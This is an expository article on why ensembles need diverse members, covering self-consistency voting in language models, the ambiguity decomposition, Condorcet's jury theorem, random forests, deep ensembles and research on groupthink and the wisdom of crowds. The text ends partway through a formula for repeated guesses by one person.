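# Why ensembles need diverse members, and why sampling one language model repeatedly supplies little diversity

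## What is an ensemble, and how can one language model form one?

An ensemble is a set of predictors, called members, and a rule that combines their answers into one. Machine learning researchers have built ensembles for decades, usually by training several models for the same task and averaging their outputs or taking a vote. Combining models helps when the other members outvote one member's mistake, which they can do only if they do not all make that mistake too.

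Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, allow a cheaper kind of ensemble. A language model can give a different response each time it receives the same question, so a researcher can ask one model the same question forty times and count the answers. Self-consistency, a method from 2022, uses this idea. Its critics argue that forty responses from one model are too similar to make a good ensemble, and they propose varying the instructions that accompany the question. The disagreement is about where the variation between responses should come from.

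### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program picks one of these, adds it to the text, and runs the model on the longer text, repeating until it picks a token that marks the end.

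Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, here "all". It is deterministic, so forty runs of the same model on the same text would give forty identical responses. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, so "the" comes up about one time in three. Later draws depend on the tokens already drawn, so one early word can change the rest of the response.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. The model first gives each token i a raw score uᵢ, and a formula known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature, written τ, divides the scores before that step:

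pᵢ = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

In the textbook example the four scores are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, and the probabilities change with temperature as follows.

| Next word | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Sampling at a low temperature comes close to greedy decoding, and a high temperature makes the four words almost equally likely. Real vocabularies contain many thousands of tokens. Jurafsky and Martin point out that although each improbable token is rarely drawn, together they are drawn often enough to produce weird sentences. Practitioners therefore lower the temperature, or restrict each draw to the k most probable tokens (top-k sampling).

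The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities. The notation p(y | q, w) means the probability of response y to question q under prompt w. The prompt is the set of instructions and worked examples that a language model receives along with the question. If the question, prompt and sampling settings stay fixed, every sample comes from the same distribution, p(y | q, w).

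For problems that take several steps, the response usually contains reasoning as well as an answer. In chain-of-thought prompting, which Jason Wei and colleagues proposed in 2022, the worked examples in the prompt include their intermediate steps, and the model continues in the same style. For example, if a parking lot holds 3 cars and 2 more arrive, the model writes out the addition before it answers 5. Many newer models do this without being prompted. When Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues tested a range of models for *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), they left out chain-of-thought instructions for "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, because these had already been trained to reason step by step.

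Many chains of thought can end in the same final answer. The probability of an answer a is the sum of the probabilities of all responses that end in a. The probabilities of all possible answers form the answer distribution for that question under that prompt, and the most probable answer is the modal answer. Greedy decoding does not always find the modal answer, because it follows a single path by choosing the most probable token at each step, and that path may end in an answer that most other paths do not reach.

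### Self-consistency

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, based their method on this gap between the greedy path and the bulk of the distribution. In one of their examples, the model must find the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B subtracted the first 20 miles from 60 but not the last 15, and answered 40. Two sampled responses reached the correct answer of 25, one by subtracting both distances from 60 and the other by first placing the second stop at mile 45.

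The procedure starts from an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt. The program samples m responses to the same question under that same prompt, independently of one another. From each response i it extracts the final answer aᵢ, for instance the first number after the words "The answer is", and sets the reasoning aside. It then returns the answer that occurs most often:

arg maxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

where 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if response i ended in answer a and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues call this a majority vote. Strictly it is a plurality vote, because the winner needs more votes than any other answer and does not need more than half.

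An invented example shows the difference. A bakery makes 4 trays of 12 rolls, sells 30 rolls, and gives away half of what remains. How many rolls are left? Suppose that five samples come out like this:

| Sample | Reasoning | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 12 = 48; 48 − 30 = 18; half of 18 is 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 × 12 = 48; 48 − 30 = 18; forgets to halve | 18 |
| 3 | 30 rolls are two and a half trays, so one and a half trays remain; half of that is three quarters of a tray | 9 |
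| 4 | 4 × 12 = 46; 46 − 30 = 16; half of 16 is 8 | 8 |
| 5 | Halves the 30 instead of the remainder; 48 − 15 = 33 | 33 |

The vote returns 9, which is correct, although only two of the five samples gave that answer. The three wrong samples each made a different mistake and gave a different answer, so their votes were split. If samples 4 and 5 had also forgotten to halve, 18 would have won by three votes to two. The method relies on a hypothesis, stated by Wang and colleagues, that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to agree on the final answer more than incorrect ones do.

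Votes can also be weighted by the probability that the model assigns to each response, adjusted for length. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, PaLM-540B scored 74.1% with these weights and 74.4% when every vote counted equally. The weights made little difference because the model assigned similar probabilities to its right and wrong responses.

The name "self-ensemble" comes from the same paper. A typical ensemble combines several separately trained models, whereas self-consistency gets all its members from one model. It needs no further training, no human labels and no second model to check the work. Rival methods at the time required training either a verifier to grade solutions or a re-ranker on human annotations.

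PaLM-540B, a model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), answered 56.5% of the GSM8K questions correctly with greedy chain-of-thought decoding. The plurality vote over 40 samples per question was correct on 74.4%, averaged over ten runs, with a temperature of 0.7 and each token drawn from the 40 most likely. The best earlier result was 55%, from a fine-tuned GPT-3 with a 175-billion-parameter verifier. Gains elsewhere were often smaller. PaLM-540B rose from 85.2% to 88.7% on the harder part of the ARC question set, and the much weaker UL2-20B rose from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K. Wang and colleagues advised starting with 5 or 10 samples, which gave most of the benefit in most cases.

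These figures are now out of date. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), a base model with 1.7 billion parameters scores 75.44% on GSM8K under a chain-of-thought prompt with four worked examples. That is slightly higher than PaLM-540B's score with forty votes, though PaLM-540B has about three hundred times as many parameters. The largest base model in the Qwen3 series scores 94.39%. By early 2025, frontier models scored around 95%, and Vendrow and colleagues found that the share of faulty questions in GSM8K was larger than the share those models got wrong.

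When a strong model takes an easy test, it makes few errors for voting to correct. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 98% with one response to 99.6% with fifteen, at about fifteen times the cost.

The method is still used on small models, where errors remain common. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, studied models of half a billion and one billion parameters with five samples per question. They compared voting on every question with a hypothetical "oracle" that votes only where voting will help and uses a single response on the rest. The oracle was more accurate in all twelve comparisons and used less than a third of the computation. No real system can identify those questions perfectly in advance, so the oracle's result is an upper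 bound, but it shows that voting replaced a correct single response with a wrong answer on some questions.

### Making the members differ

There are three ways to get different responses to the same question. The simplest is to sample repeatedly from the same model with the same prompt, as self-consistency does. Raising the temperature makes these samples more varied, but only by changing the single distribution they are all drawn from.

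A researcher can instead form a prompt ensemble by giving each member a different prompt. The researcher might tell one member to reason step by step and another to answer as a scientist would, or give each different worked examples. The model stays the same, but p(y | q, w₁) and p(y | q, w₂) are different distributions, so the members can have different modal answers. Wang and colleagues included two simple prompt ensembles among their comparisons in 2022.

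Using different models is the most thorough option, since the members then differ in training as well as instructions. It is also the most demanding, because people who run models on their own hardware have to hold several in memory, and people who chose one model for its quality or price may not want to mix in others.

How to choose the ensemble's single answer is a separate decision. A vote counts only the final answers, so an answer that only one member gives has almost no chance, however good its reasoning. A checker examines the responses one by one. In best-of-N, the program samples N responses, a scoring model or some other test rates each of them, and the program returns the highest-rated one even if no other member agrees with it. Coverage, the share of questions for which at least one sample is correct, limits even a perfect checker. If only sample 3 in the bakery example had reached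 the correct answer, 9, and two others had agreed on 18, the vote would have failed, but a good checker could still have succeeded.

Some systems combine counting answers with a model's judgement. In Loo's experiments, for example, a second language model read all the responses and picked the most consistent answer.

### The claim that repeated samples are too alike

Hu, Lau and colleagues (2025) argue against repeated sampling in *Dipper*, a paper presented at the natural language processing conference EMNLP, to motivate their method for building prompt ensembles from a single model. They write that a group whose members all think the same way is likely to reason less robustly than a group with diverse styles of thinking, and they mention "groupthink" as the human example. They expect the same of language models, so an ensemble of identical members should gain less than a diverse one. They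 argue that self-consistency has this weakness because its members rely on random sampling to differ but "will nonetheless still be sampling from the same distribution", namely p(y | q, w) with one fixed w. This limits their diversity and therefore the possible gain.

Wang and colleagues also credit diversity for their results. As evidence, they tested beam search, a decoding method that keeps several of the most probable partial responses and so produces less varied outputs. Voting over beam-search outputs did worse than voting over samples. The two papers disagree about whether sampling under one prompt supplies enough diversity. Wang and colleagues describe their samples as a diverse set of reasoning paths, while Hu and colleagues regard the same procedure as the standard example of too little diversity.

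"Diversity" can refer to differences in the responses' wording, reasoning, final answers, or mistakes. Samples 1 and 3 in the bakery example reach the same answer by different reasoning, but a vote counts only the answers.

The claim also combines several statements that could be true or false independently. One is the general principle that an ensemble gains more when its members make different errors. Another is a comparison with human groups, which may or may not fit a set of samples that never see each other. The samples share a distribution because of how they are generated, but how much this limits them has to be measured, since an answer distribution can put nearly all its probability on one answer or spread it over dozens. The proposed remedy, using different prompts, also needs its own evidence. The prompts have to produce different mistakes without producing many more of them, and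 the resulting ensemble has to beat repeated sampling with the same number of responses.

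## Why does an ensemble gain when its members differ?

An ensemble gains more when its members make different errors. This principle underlies the case against repeated sampling, but it is much older than language models. For members that predict numbers, it follows from a few lines of algebra. Voting is more complicated, because some patterns of disagreement make a vote less accurate.

### Averaging numbers

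Suppose each member of an ensemble predicts a number, the ensemble returns the mean of these predictions, and error is the squared distance from the true value. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, showed that the ensemble's error equals the members' average error minus the average squared distance of their predictions from the mean. They called this spread the "ambiguity" of the ensemble, and the equation is now called the ambiguity decomposition.

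To prove it, write xᵢ for the prediction of member i, x̄ for the mean and t for the true value. The gap between a member's prediction and the truth has two parts, one from the prediction to the mean and one from the mean to the truth:

xᵢ − t = (xᵢ − x̄) + (x̄ − t)

Squaring both sides gives

(xᵢ − t)² = (xᵢ − x̄)² + 2(xᵢ − x̄)(x̄ − t) + (x̄ − t)²

Now average over all members. The middle term disappears, because the deviations xᵢ − x̄ add up to zero and x̄ − t is the same for every member. Rearranging what remains gives

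(x̄ − t)² = (1/m) Σᵢ (xᵢ − t)² − (1/m) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here are two small ensembles for a true value of 100:

| Members | Mean | Ensemble error | Average member error | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 114 | 102 | 4 | 148 | 144 |
| 112 and 114 | 113 | 169 | 170 | 1 |

Both ensembles contain the member that predicts 114, and their other members are about equally accurate, since 90 is off by 10 and 112 is off by 12. Averaging 90 and 114 cancels most of the error because one is too low and the other is too high. Averaging 112 and 114 gives a mean that is still too high because both predictions are too high.

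The spread is never negative, so the mean's error is never larger than the average error of the members. It can be larger than the best member's error. For example, 112 alone has an error of 144, while the mean of 112 and 114 has an error of 169. If all the members are identical, the spread is zero and averaging does not reduce the error. Krogh and Vedelsby remark that a million identical networks hold no more information than one.

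Researchers can measure the spread without knowing the true value, because it depends only on the members' predictions. Krogh and Vedelsby used it to choose which new examples were worth labeling. If the spread is large, the average member error must be at least as large, because the ensemble's own error cannot be negative. But members can also be wrong when the spread is small, as with the predictions 112 and 114.

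More spread helps only if it does not worsen the average member by as much. Krogh and Vedelsby tried to increase the spread among five small networks that were learning a simple step-shaped function from 200 examples. They withheld a different 40 examples from each network, so the networks' training data differed, but each had less to learn from. The ensemble's error was about the same as when they withheld nothing, and in other versions of the experiment either approach could give the lower error.

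### What averaging removes

The ambiguity decomposition applies to one particular set of predictions. *Generalization error of ensemble estimators* (Ueda and Nakano, 1996) derives the average error over many repetitions of building the ensemble, for instance with fresh training data each time. This average error depends on the members' bias, variance and covariance. A member's bias is the gap between its average prediction over these repetitions and the true value. Its variance is the average squared distance between its individual predictions and that average. The covariance of two members measures how far their predictions move together from one repetition to the next, and it is positive if they tend to be above their own averages at the same time.

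The expected squared error of any predictor is its squared bias plus its variance. For an ensemble that averages, the bias is the mean of the members' biases. The variance is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, one for each ordered pair of different members, divided by m². Writing "variance" and "covariance" for the averages of these quantities, this gives

expected error = bias² + (1/m) × variance + (1 − 1/m) × covariance

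If the true values contain random noise, the noise adds a further term that no predictor can remove.

Suppose every member has a bias of 5 and a variance of 100, and every pair has a covariance of 30. A single member has an expected error of 25 + 100 = 125. Ten members have an expected error of 25 + 10 + 27 = 62. A thousand members have an expected error just over 55, and adding more can't bring it below 55, which is the squared bias plus the covariance. If the covariance were zero, the expected error with ten members would be 35.

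Averaging thus removes the variation that members do not share and leaves the bias and the covariance. Another 1994 paper, *Bias, Variance and the Combination of Least Squares Estimators*, describes a case in which the covariance is zero because each member learns from a data set independent of the others'. When members learn from the same data, the covariance is not guaranteed to be zero.

### Condorcet's theorem

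Voting on a yes-or-no question needs a different argument, because a wrong answer is neither too high nor too low. The French mathematician Condorcet published the classical argument in 1785. He assumed that voters decide independently and that each has the same probability p of being right. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 if p is above one half, and falls if p is below one half.

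Five voters who are each right 60% of the time reach a correct majority when three, four or all five of them are right. The probability is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.683

or 68.3%. With 25 such voters the figure is about 85%, and with 101 it is about 98%. Five voters who are each right 40% of the time reach a correct majority only 31.7% of the time, which is worse than one of them alone.

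Adding voters two at a time shows why one half is the threshold. In a group with an odd number of voters, two newcomers can change the result only if the existing majority is a single vote. The other votes then cancel out and one voter decides. The newcomers correct a wrong result if the deciding voter is wrong and both of them are right, which has probability (1 − p)p². They overturn a right result with probability p(1 − p)². At p = 0.6 these are 0.144 and 0.096, and a correction is the more likely of the two whenever p exceeds one half.

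Adding votes raises accuracy slowly when voters are only slightly better than chance. In *Odds Law*, a theoretical report on building reliable systems from unreliable parts, Aksu (2026) estimates that voters who are right 55% of the time would need about 1,400 independent votes to reach 99.9% accuracy. When a question has many possible answers, as in the bakery example, the correct one only needs to be more probable than each wrong answer.

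### The effective number of votes

Condorcet assumed independence, but voters with the same information or the same habits often make the same mistakes. The variance calculation for averages also shows how much this costs a vote. Let Xᵢ be 1 if vote i is right and 0 if it is wrong. The mean of these scores, X̄, is the share of the vote that goes to the correct answer. Each score has variance σ² = p(1 − p). If every pair of votes has correlation ρ, every pair has covariance ρσ², and the variance of the vote share is

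Var(X̄) = (1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

A group of k independent votes would have a variance of σ²/k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives the effective number of votes:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Eight votes with a correlation of ρ = 0.3 are equivalent to 8/3.1, or about 2.6, independent votes. As the number of votes grows, the equivalent number of independent votes approaches 1/ρ, or about 3.3.

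| Correlation ρ | 8 votes | 40 votes | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 40 | none |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 8.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

At a correlation of 0.3, going from 8 votes to 40 adds about half an independent vote. The correlation in this formula is measured across questions, so it is high if voters tend to fail on the same ones. Samples from one prompt can be highly correlated in this sense even though the model draws them independently for each question.

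The effective number measures how much the vote share varies. It does not give the accuracy of the vote, which Aksu derives separately. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and all voters have the same chance of getting a given question right, but this chance differs between questions. If the votes on each question are independent, a very large group gets every question right where the chance is above one half and every question wrong where it is below.

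Two invented groups show how far accuracy and the effective number can come apart:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Each voter's chance of being right | 90% on half the questions, 60% on the other half | 80% on nine tenths of the questions, 30% on one tenth |
| Average accuracy of one voter | 75% | 75% |
| Correlation ρ | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Limit of the effective number | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Accuracy of a very large vote | 100% | 90% |

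If nine independent voters were each right 75% of the time, their majority would be right about 95% of the time, but neither group matches that figure. In group A, the majority still approaches the right answers as voters are added, only more slowly because the voters are correlated. Group B includes questions that most voters get wrong, and adding voters makes a wrong majority on those questions more certain.

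### When disagreement hurts a vote

When an ensemble averages its members' numerical predictions, more spread among them always lowers the ensemble's error if the average member error stays fixed. This rule doesn't hold when members vote. If three voters each answer exactly six of ten yes-or-no questions correctly, the group's score depends on how the 18 correct votes are distributed across the questions.

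| Pattern of correct votes | Questions the majority gets right |
|---|---|
| Exactly two voters are right on nine questions, and none on the tenth | 9 |
| All three voters give identical answers | 6 |
| All three are right on four questions, and only one is right on each of the other six | 4 |

A group can score 9 because no question uses more than the two correct votes it needs. In the group that scores 4, four questions each get three correct votes, one more than they need, and the other six each get only one, which is outvoted. Those voters disagree on six of the ten questions, yet they do worse than three copies of one voter. Three independent voters with the same accuracy would average about 6.5, which is better than three copies but well below the best arrangement.

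Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, connect this to a distinction that Gavin Brown and Ludmila Kuncheva drew in 2010. Diversity is "good" when members dissent from a correct majority and "bad" when they dissent from a wrong one. For questions with two possible answers,

error of the vote = average member error − good diversity + bad diversity

where each kind of diversity is the share of members who dissent, averaged over all the questions. In the group that scores 9, one third of the voters dissent from a correct majority on nine questions out of ten, so the error is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. In the group that scores 4, one third dissent from a wrong majority on six out of ten, so the error is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

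A correct vote that loses to a wrong majority adds diversity without helping the result. Measuring disagreement alone cannot separate diversity that helps from diversity that doesn't, because that requires knowing which majorities are right.

### A common framework for averages and votes

The results for averages and votes look unrelated, and researchers have proposed dozens of ways to measure diversity in classification. Wood and colleagues instead derive a measure from the loss, the rule that scores a prediction against the truth. Squared error is one loss. Another, 0/1 loss, is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Cross-entropy, used when members output probabilities, grows as the probability assigned to the correct answer falls.

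Given a loss, Wood and colleagues define the ensemble's answer as the one with the smallest average loss relative to the members' answers. For squared error this is the ordinary mean. For cross-entropy it is a geometric mean of the probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. For 0/1 loss it is the answer that most members give, so the plurality vote in self-consistency belongs to the same family as an average. They then prove that for squared error, cross-entropy and a range of other losses,

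expected loss = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity

where diversity is the expected average loss between the ensemble's answer and the members' answers. ("Bias" here means the loss of a member's typical prediction, which for squared error is the squared gap used above.)

For squared error, this diversity term is Krogh and Vedelsby's spread, averaged over repetitions. The ten members with a squared bias of 25, a variance of 100 and a covariance of 30 have an expected spread of 63. The new formula gives 25 + 100 − 63 = 62, the same error as Ueda and Nakano's formula. Covariance and diversity reflect the same dependence between members, but in opposite directions, because members that move together have high covariance and little spread.

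An ensemble can also reduce bias if its members are of different kinds. Members of the same kind, which differ only by chance, have the same typical prediction, so the ensemble inherits its bias. Members of different kinds can have different typical predictions, whose errors may partly cancel. Suppose the true value is 100 and two kinds of member typically predict 95 and 109. Their squared biases average 53, but their mean prediction is 102, with a squared bias of only 4. Repeated samples under one prompt are members of the same kind, whereas changing the prompt may shift the typical answer. That shift doesn't always help, because members that typically predict 105 and 109 have a mean of 107, which is worse than using the better kind alone.

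The equation does not hold for 0/1 loss. Wood and colleagues prove that, for any rule for combining answers, the difference between the average member's error and the ensemble's error depends on the correct answers. They still define the effect of diversity on a vote as that difference, but the effect can be negative, as it is for the three voters who score 4.

Experiments by Wood and colleagues show how easy it is to misread a link between diversity and accuracy. When they enlarged ensembles of small neural networks without changing the networks themselves, diversity tracked the reduction in classification error with an r² above 0.99. Bias and variance had stayed constant, so only diversity could account for the change. When they instead fixed the ensemble at ten decision trees and varied the trees' depth, r² fell to about 0.59, because the members were changing. In a test on handwritten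 digits, networks with 20 hidden units formed a more diverse ensemble than networks with 100, but the ensemble of larger networks was more accurate. Wood and colleagues conclude that ensembles should balance bias, variance and diversity rather than maximize diversity alone.

### Random forests

Random forests are the classic example of an ensemble that improves when its members are made weaker. A decision tree classifies an example with a series of yes-or-no tests on its features, and a forest combines the votes of many trees. An earlier method, bagging, trains each tree on a different random resample of the training data. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) added a second source of randomness by limiting each test to a random selection of features. This can weaken a tree by withholding the most informative feature, but it also keeps the trees from all relying on the same one.

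Breiman proved that the error of a forest settles at a limit as trees are added, and bounded that limit by two quantities. The strength s is the average margin by which the trees' votes for the right class exceed those for the most popular wrong class, as a share of all votes. The mean correlation ρ̄ measures how far those margins rise and fall together from tree to tree. If s is positive,

error ≤ ρ̄(1 − s²)/s²

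The forest is wrong when its margin falls below zero. Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability of this to at most the variance of the margin divided by s², and that variance is at most ρ̄(1 − s²).

With a strength of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.2, the bound is 0.36. Halving the correlation halves the bound to 0.18. But if the change that halves the correlation also lowers the strength to 0.4, the bound rises to 0.53. The bound is often far above the actual error, so it is more useful for showing this trade-off than for predicting a forest's accuracy.

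Wood and colleagues observed the trade-off on handwritten digits. A random forest with few trees did worse than a bagged ensemble of the same size, but it overtook bagging as both grew. The forest's trees varied more individually, and a small ensemble could not cancel enough of that variation. On California housing prices, 30 bagged trees of unlimited depth had a mean squared error of 0.30, while a forest of 30 trees had an error of 0.28.

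### Deep ensembles

Neural networks differ even without such measures. Training starts from random parameters, or weights, and two networks with the same design and data end up with different weights if they start from different ones. A set of large networks trained this way is called a deep ensemble. Its success was somewhat puzzling because researchers had done nothing else to make the members differ.

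In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) compared networks trained from separate random starts with networks sampled around a single trained solution. They produced the samples by altering the trained network's weights, for example by moving them in random directions or by drawing new ones from a distribution fitted to the last steps of training. They also saved copies of a network at different points in one training run. The altered networks could have weights far from the original's and still make very similar predictions.

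In one test, networks trained to recognize animals and vehicles were shown photographs of house numbers. The test used Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how much five networks' predicted probabilities differed. The divergence is zero if the probabilities are identical.

| Source of the five networks | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Separate random starts | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
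| Copies saved during one training run | 0.153 |
| Fitted distribution that lets weights vary together | 0.087 |
| Fitted distribution that varies each weight separately | 0.034 |

On ordinary test images, the networks trained from separate starts also combined accuracy and disagreement better. This advantage grew with harder tasks and more powerful networks. Fort and colleagues concluded that separate starts lead to distinct solutions of similar accuracy, while sampling around one solution produces variations on it. Using both methods together worked better than using either alone.

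The debate about self-consistency raises a similar question, but Fort and colleagues varied a network's weights, whereas repeated sampling keeps a language model's weights fixed and varies only the random draws. Their result is therefore a precedent for the argument against repeated sampling but does not test it. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, still explains the success of deep ensembles as Fort and colleagues did, and notes that ensembles of five are common in practice and that larger ones bring diminishing returns.

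Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, question whether more diversity would improve these ensembles. They accept that members must make different errors, and they define diversity as the members' average loss minus the ensemble's loss, so it equals the ensemble's gain over its average member. But they are concerned that trying to increase diversity could make the individual members worse.

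Researchers trained 574 ensembles to classify images, using four methods that reward or penalize disagreement during training. Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. It worsened 61% of 134 ensembles of large networks and made no statistically significant difference to another 29%. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, accuracy fell from 71.49% with ordinary training to 71.10% with a moderate reward for disagreement and 70.16% with a strong one. Penalizing disagreement maintained or improved the accuracy of 74% of the large-network ensembles it was tried on.

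Abe and colleagues attribute the contrast to the predictions that members already get right. A training method cannot add disagreement only on the examples that the ensemble would otherwise get wrong, because those examples are not known in advance. Large networks are already correct and confident on most examples, and any disagreement added there must make at least one member less sure of the right answer. Small networks make more errors that disagreement can correct. If this explanation is right, large networks should still benefit from disagreement when they estimate numbers, because one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate, and Abe and colleagues found that they do. By the same reasoning, if a language model already answers a question correctly under its usual prompt, a new prompt can at best preserve that answer.

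These experiments rewarded differences in the members' predictions, and Abe and colleagues left aside methods that act on the networks' internal features. Rame and Cord (2021) had used such a method in *DICE*, training members to make the same prediction for different reasons. The method discouraged members from sharing information irrelevant to the correct class, such as a background detail in a photograph. Five networks trained this way matched seven trained independently on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in a hundred classes. Added diversity can therefore help neural networks if the method protects each member's accuracy.

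Abe and colleagues also looked at diversity that doesn't make the individual members worse. They formed more than 1,000 ensembles from a pool of 304 trained networks, some from networks of the same design and others from different designs of similar quality. When members were equally good, mixing designs gave slightly better results. Choosing stronger networks helped much more, even though the strongest networks made nearly identical predictions. With decision trees, by contrast, the best ensembles were the most diverse.

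## How well does groupthink describe repeated sampling?

Hu and colleagues give groupthink as the human example of too little diversity. Groupthink is a failure that occurs when people in a group influence one another. The responses in self-consistency cannot do this, and are alike only because they share a model and a prompt. A closer comparison is one person answering the same question several times, and psychologists have measured how much that person gains.

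### Janis's theory and its evidence

The journalist William H. Whyte coined the word "groupthink" in 1952, and the psychologist Irving Janis developed a theory of it in the early 1970s. Janis wanted to explain how experienced advisers could approve disastrous policies, such as the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. He argued that members of a close-knit group can value agreement so much that they stop examining their plans critically. They keep doubts to themselves, treat silence as agreement and put pressure on anyone who objects.

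Janis considered this closeness, or cohesion, the most important condition for groupthink. Other conditions included isolation from outside opinion, a leader who announces a preference early, stress, and members with similar backgrounds and views. Of these conditions, only the last has an obvious counterpart in repeated sampling. Janis's remedies included appointing a devil's advocate and having several independent groups work on the same problem.

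Groupthink is a shaky basis for predictions even about human groups. The theory became popular long before researchers had tested it thoroughly. People have used it to explain the Watergate cover-up and Ford's decision to market the Edsel, but a 1998 review, *Twenty Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, reported fewer than two dozen empirical studies of it. In one of these, Esser and Lindoerfer examined the official report on the Challenger disaster and found little evidence that the group behind the launch decision was cohesive, had a biased leader or shared similar backgrounds. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, still considered the theory a useful source of research ideas. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, found that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the theory's 24 variables, with mixed results.

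### Wise crowds and social influence

Research on the "wisdom of crowds" is a firmer comparison. James Surowiecki's 2004 book of that name opens with a contest at a 1906 livestock fair, where people guessed the weight of an ox and the average of roughly 800 entries was within a pound of the right answer. Surowiecki gives four conditions for a wise crowd, and self-consistency meets some of them better than others.

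| Condition | In a crowd | In self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity of opinion | Each person has some private information or interpretation | Random draws vary the reasoning, but the model and prompt stay the same |
| Independence | People do not take their opinions from those around them | The model generates each response separately |
| Decentralization | People draw on specialized or local knowledge | No response has access to knowledge that the others lack |
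| Aggregation | Some method combines the judgments | A plurality vote combines the answers |

Groupthink violates the independence condition. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested the effects of a much milder loss of independence. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12, seated them in separate cubicles and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities had registered in 2006. Each student estimated each answer five times and earned money for estimates close to the truth. The students saw no one else's estimates on two of the questions, the group's average after each round on two others, and everyone's estimates on the remaining two.

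Lorenz and colleagues judged the groups by the geometric mean because a few very high guesses distorted the ordinary mean. The correct answer to the murder question was 198. All the students' first estimates together had an ordinary mean of 838 and a geometric mean of 174.

Information about other people's estimates greatly reduced the spread within a group of students but did not significantly reduce the group's error. By the ambiguity decomposition, the students' average individual error must then have fallen as their estimates moved closer together.

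The convergence could also mislead an outsider, since the true value now tended to lie nearer the edge of the group's range of estimates. The students became more confident than they had been when answering alone. These effects may not hold for every group. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 people in total. They found that the effect of social influence depends on how centralized the group's network is, in combination with other factors such as how the first estimates are distributed.

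Pressure to conform can't affect self-consistency, because the model generates each response without the others in its input. If all forty responses give the same wrong answer, the agreement does not come from suppressed dissent. Janis advised using independent groups, but the model already generates the responses independently, so separating them further would change nothing. More diversity has to come from different information, instructions or training.

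### Asking one person twice

In 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested whether repeated guesses from one person could work like guesses from several people. They asked people eight questions whose answers were percentages, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess, either immediately or three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues repeated the experiment with students in Belgium in *Measuring the crowd within again* (2014). The table gives the mean squared error in each version.

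| | People | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, immediately | 255 | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Original, after three weeks | 173 | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| Replication, immediately | 471 | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Replication, after three weeks | 140 | 517 | 589 | 467 |

The second guess was worse than the first in every row, but the average of the two was better than either. In the original experiment, waiting three weeks doubled the average's improvement over the first guess, from 47 to 95. In the replication, the improvement was almost the same with and without the wait, at 50 and 48. Steegen and colleagues found a benefit from waiting when they compared the average with the second guess, but they had not planned that comparison.

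*The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) compares repeated guesses from one person with guesses from different people, using 1.2 million entries in contests run by a Dutch casino chain. Visitors guessed how many small objects were in a large container, for a prize of €100,000, and many entered more than once. The average of an unlimited number of guesses from one person would be about as accurate as the average of single guesses from 1.6 to 2.1 people. Some of that benefit came from people's guesses improving during the contest, and without that improvement the equivalent was only about 1.5 people.

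A simple model explains why the limit is so low. Suppose that guess j by person i misses the truth by

μ + uᵢ + vᵢⱼ

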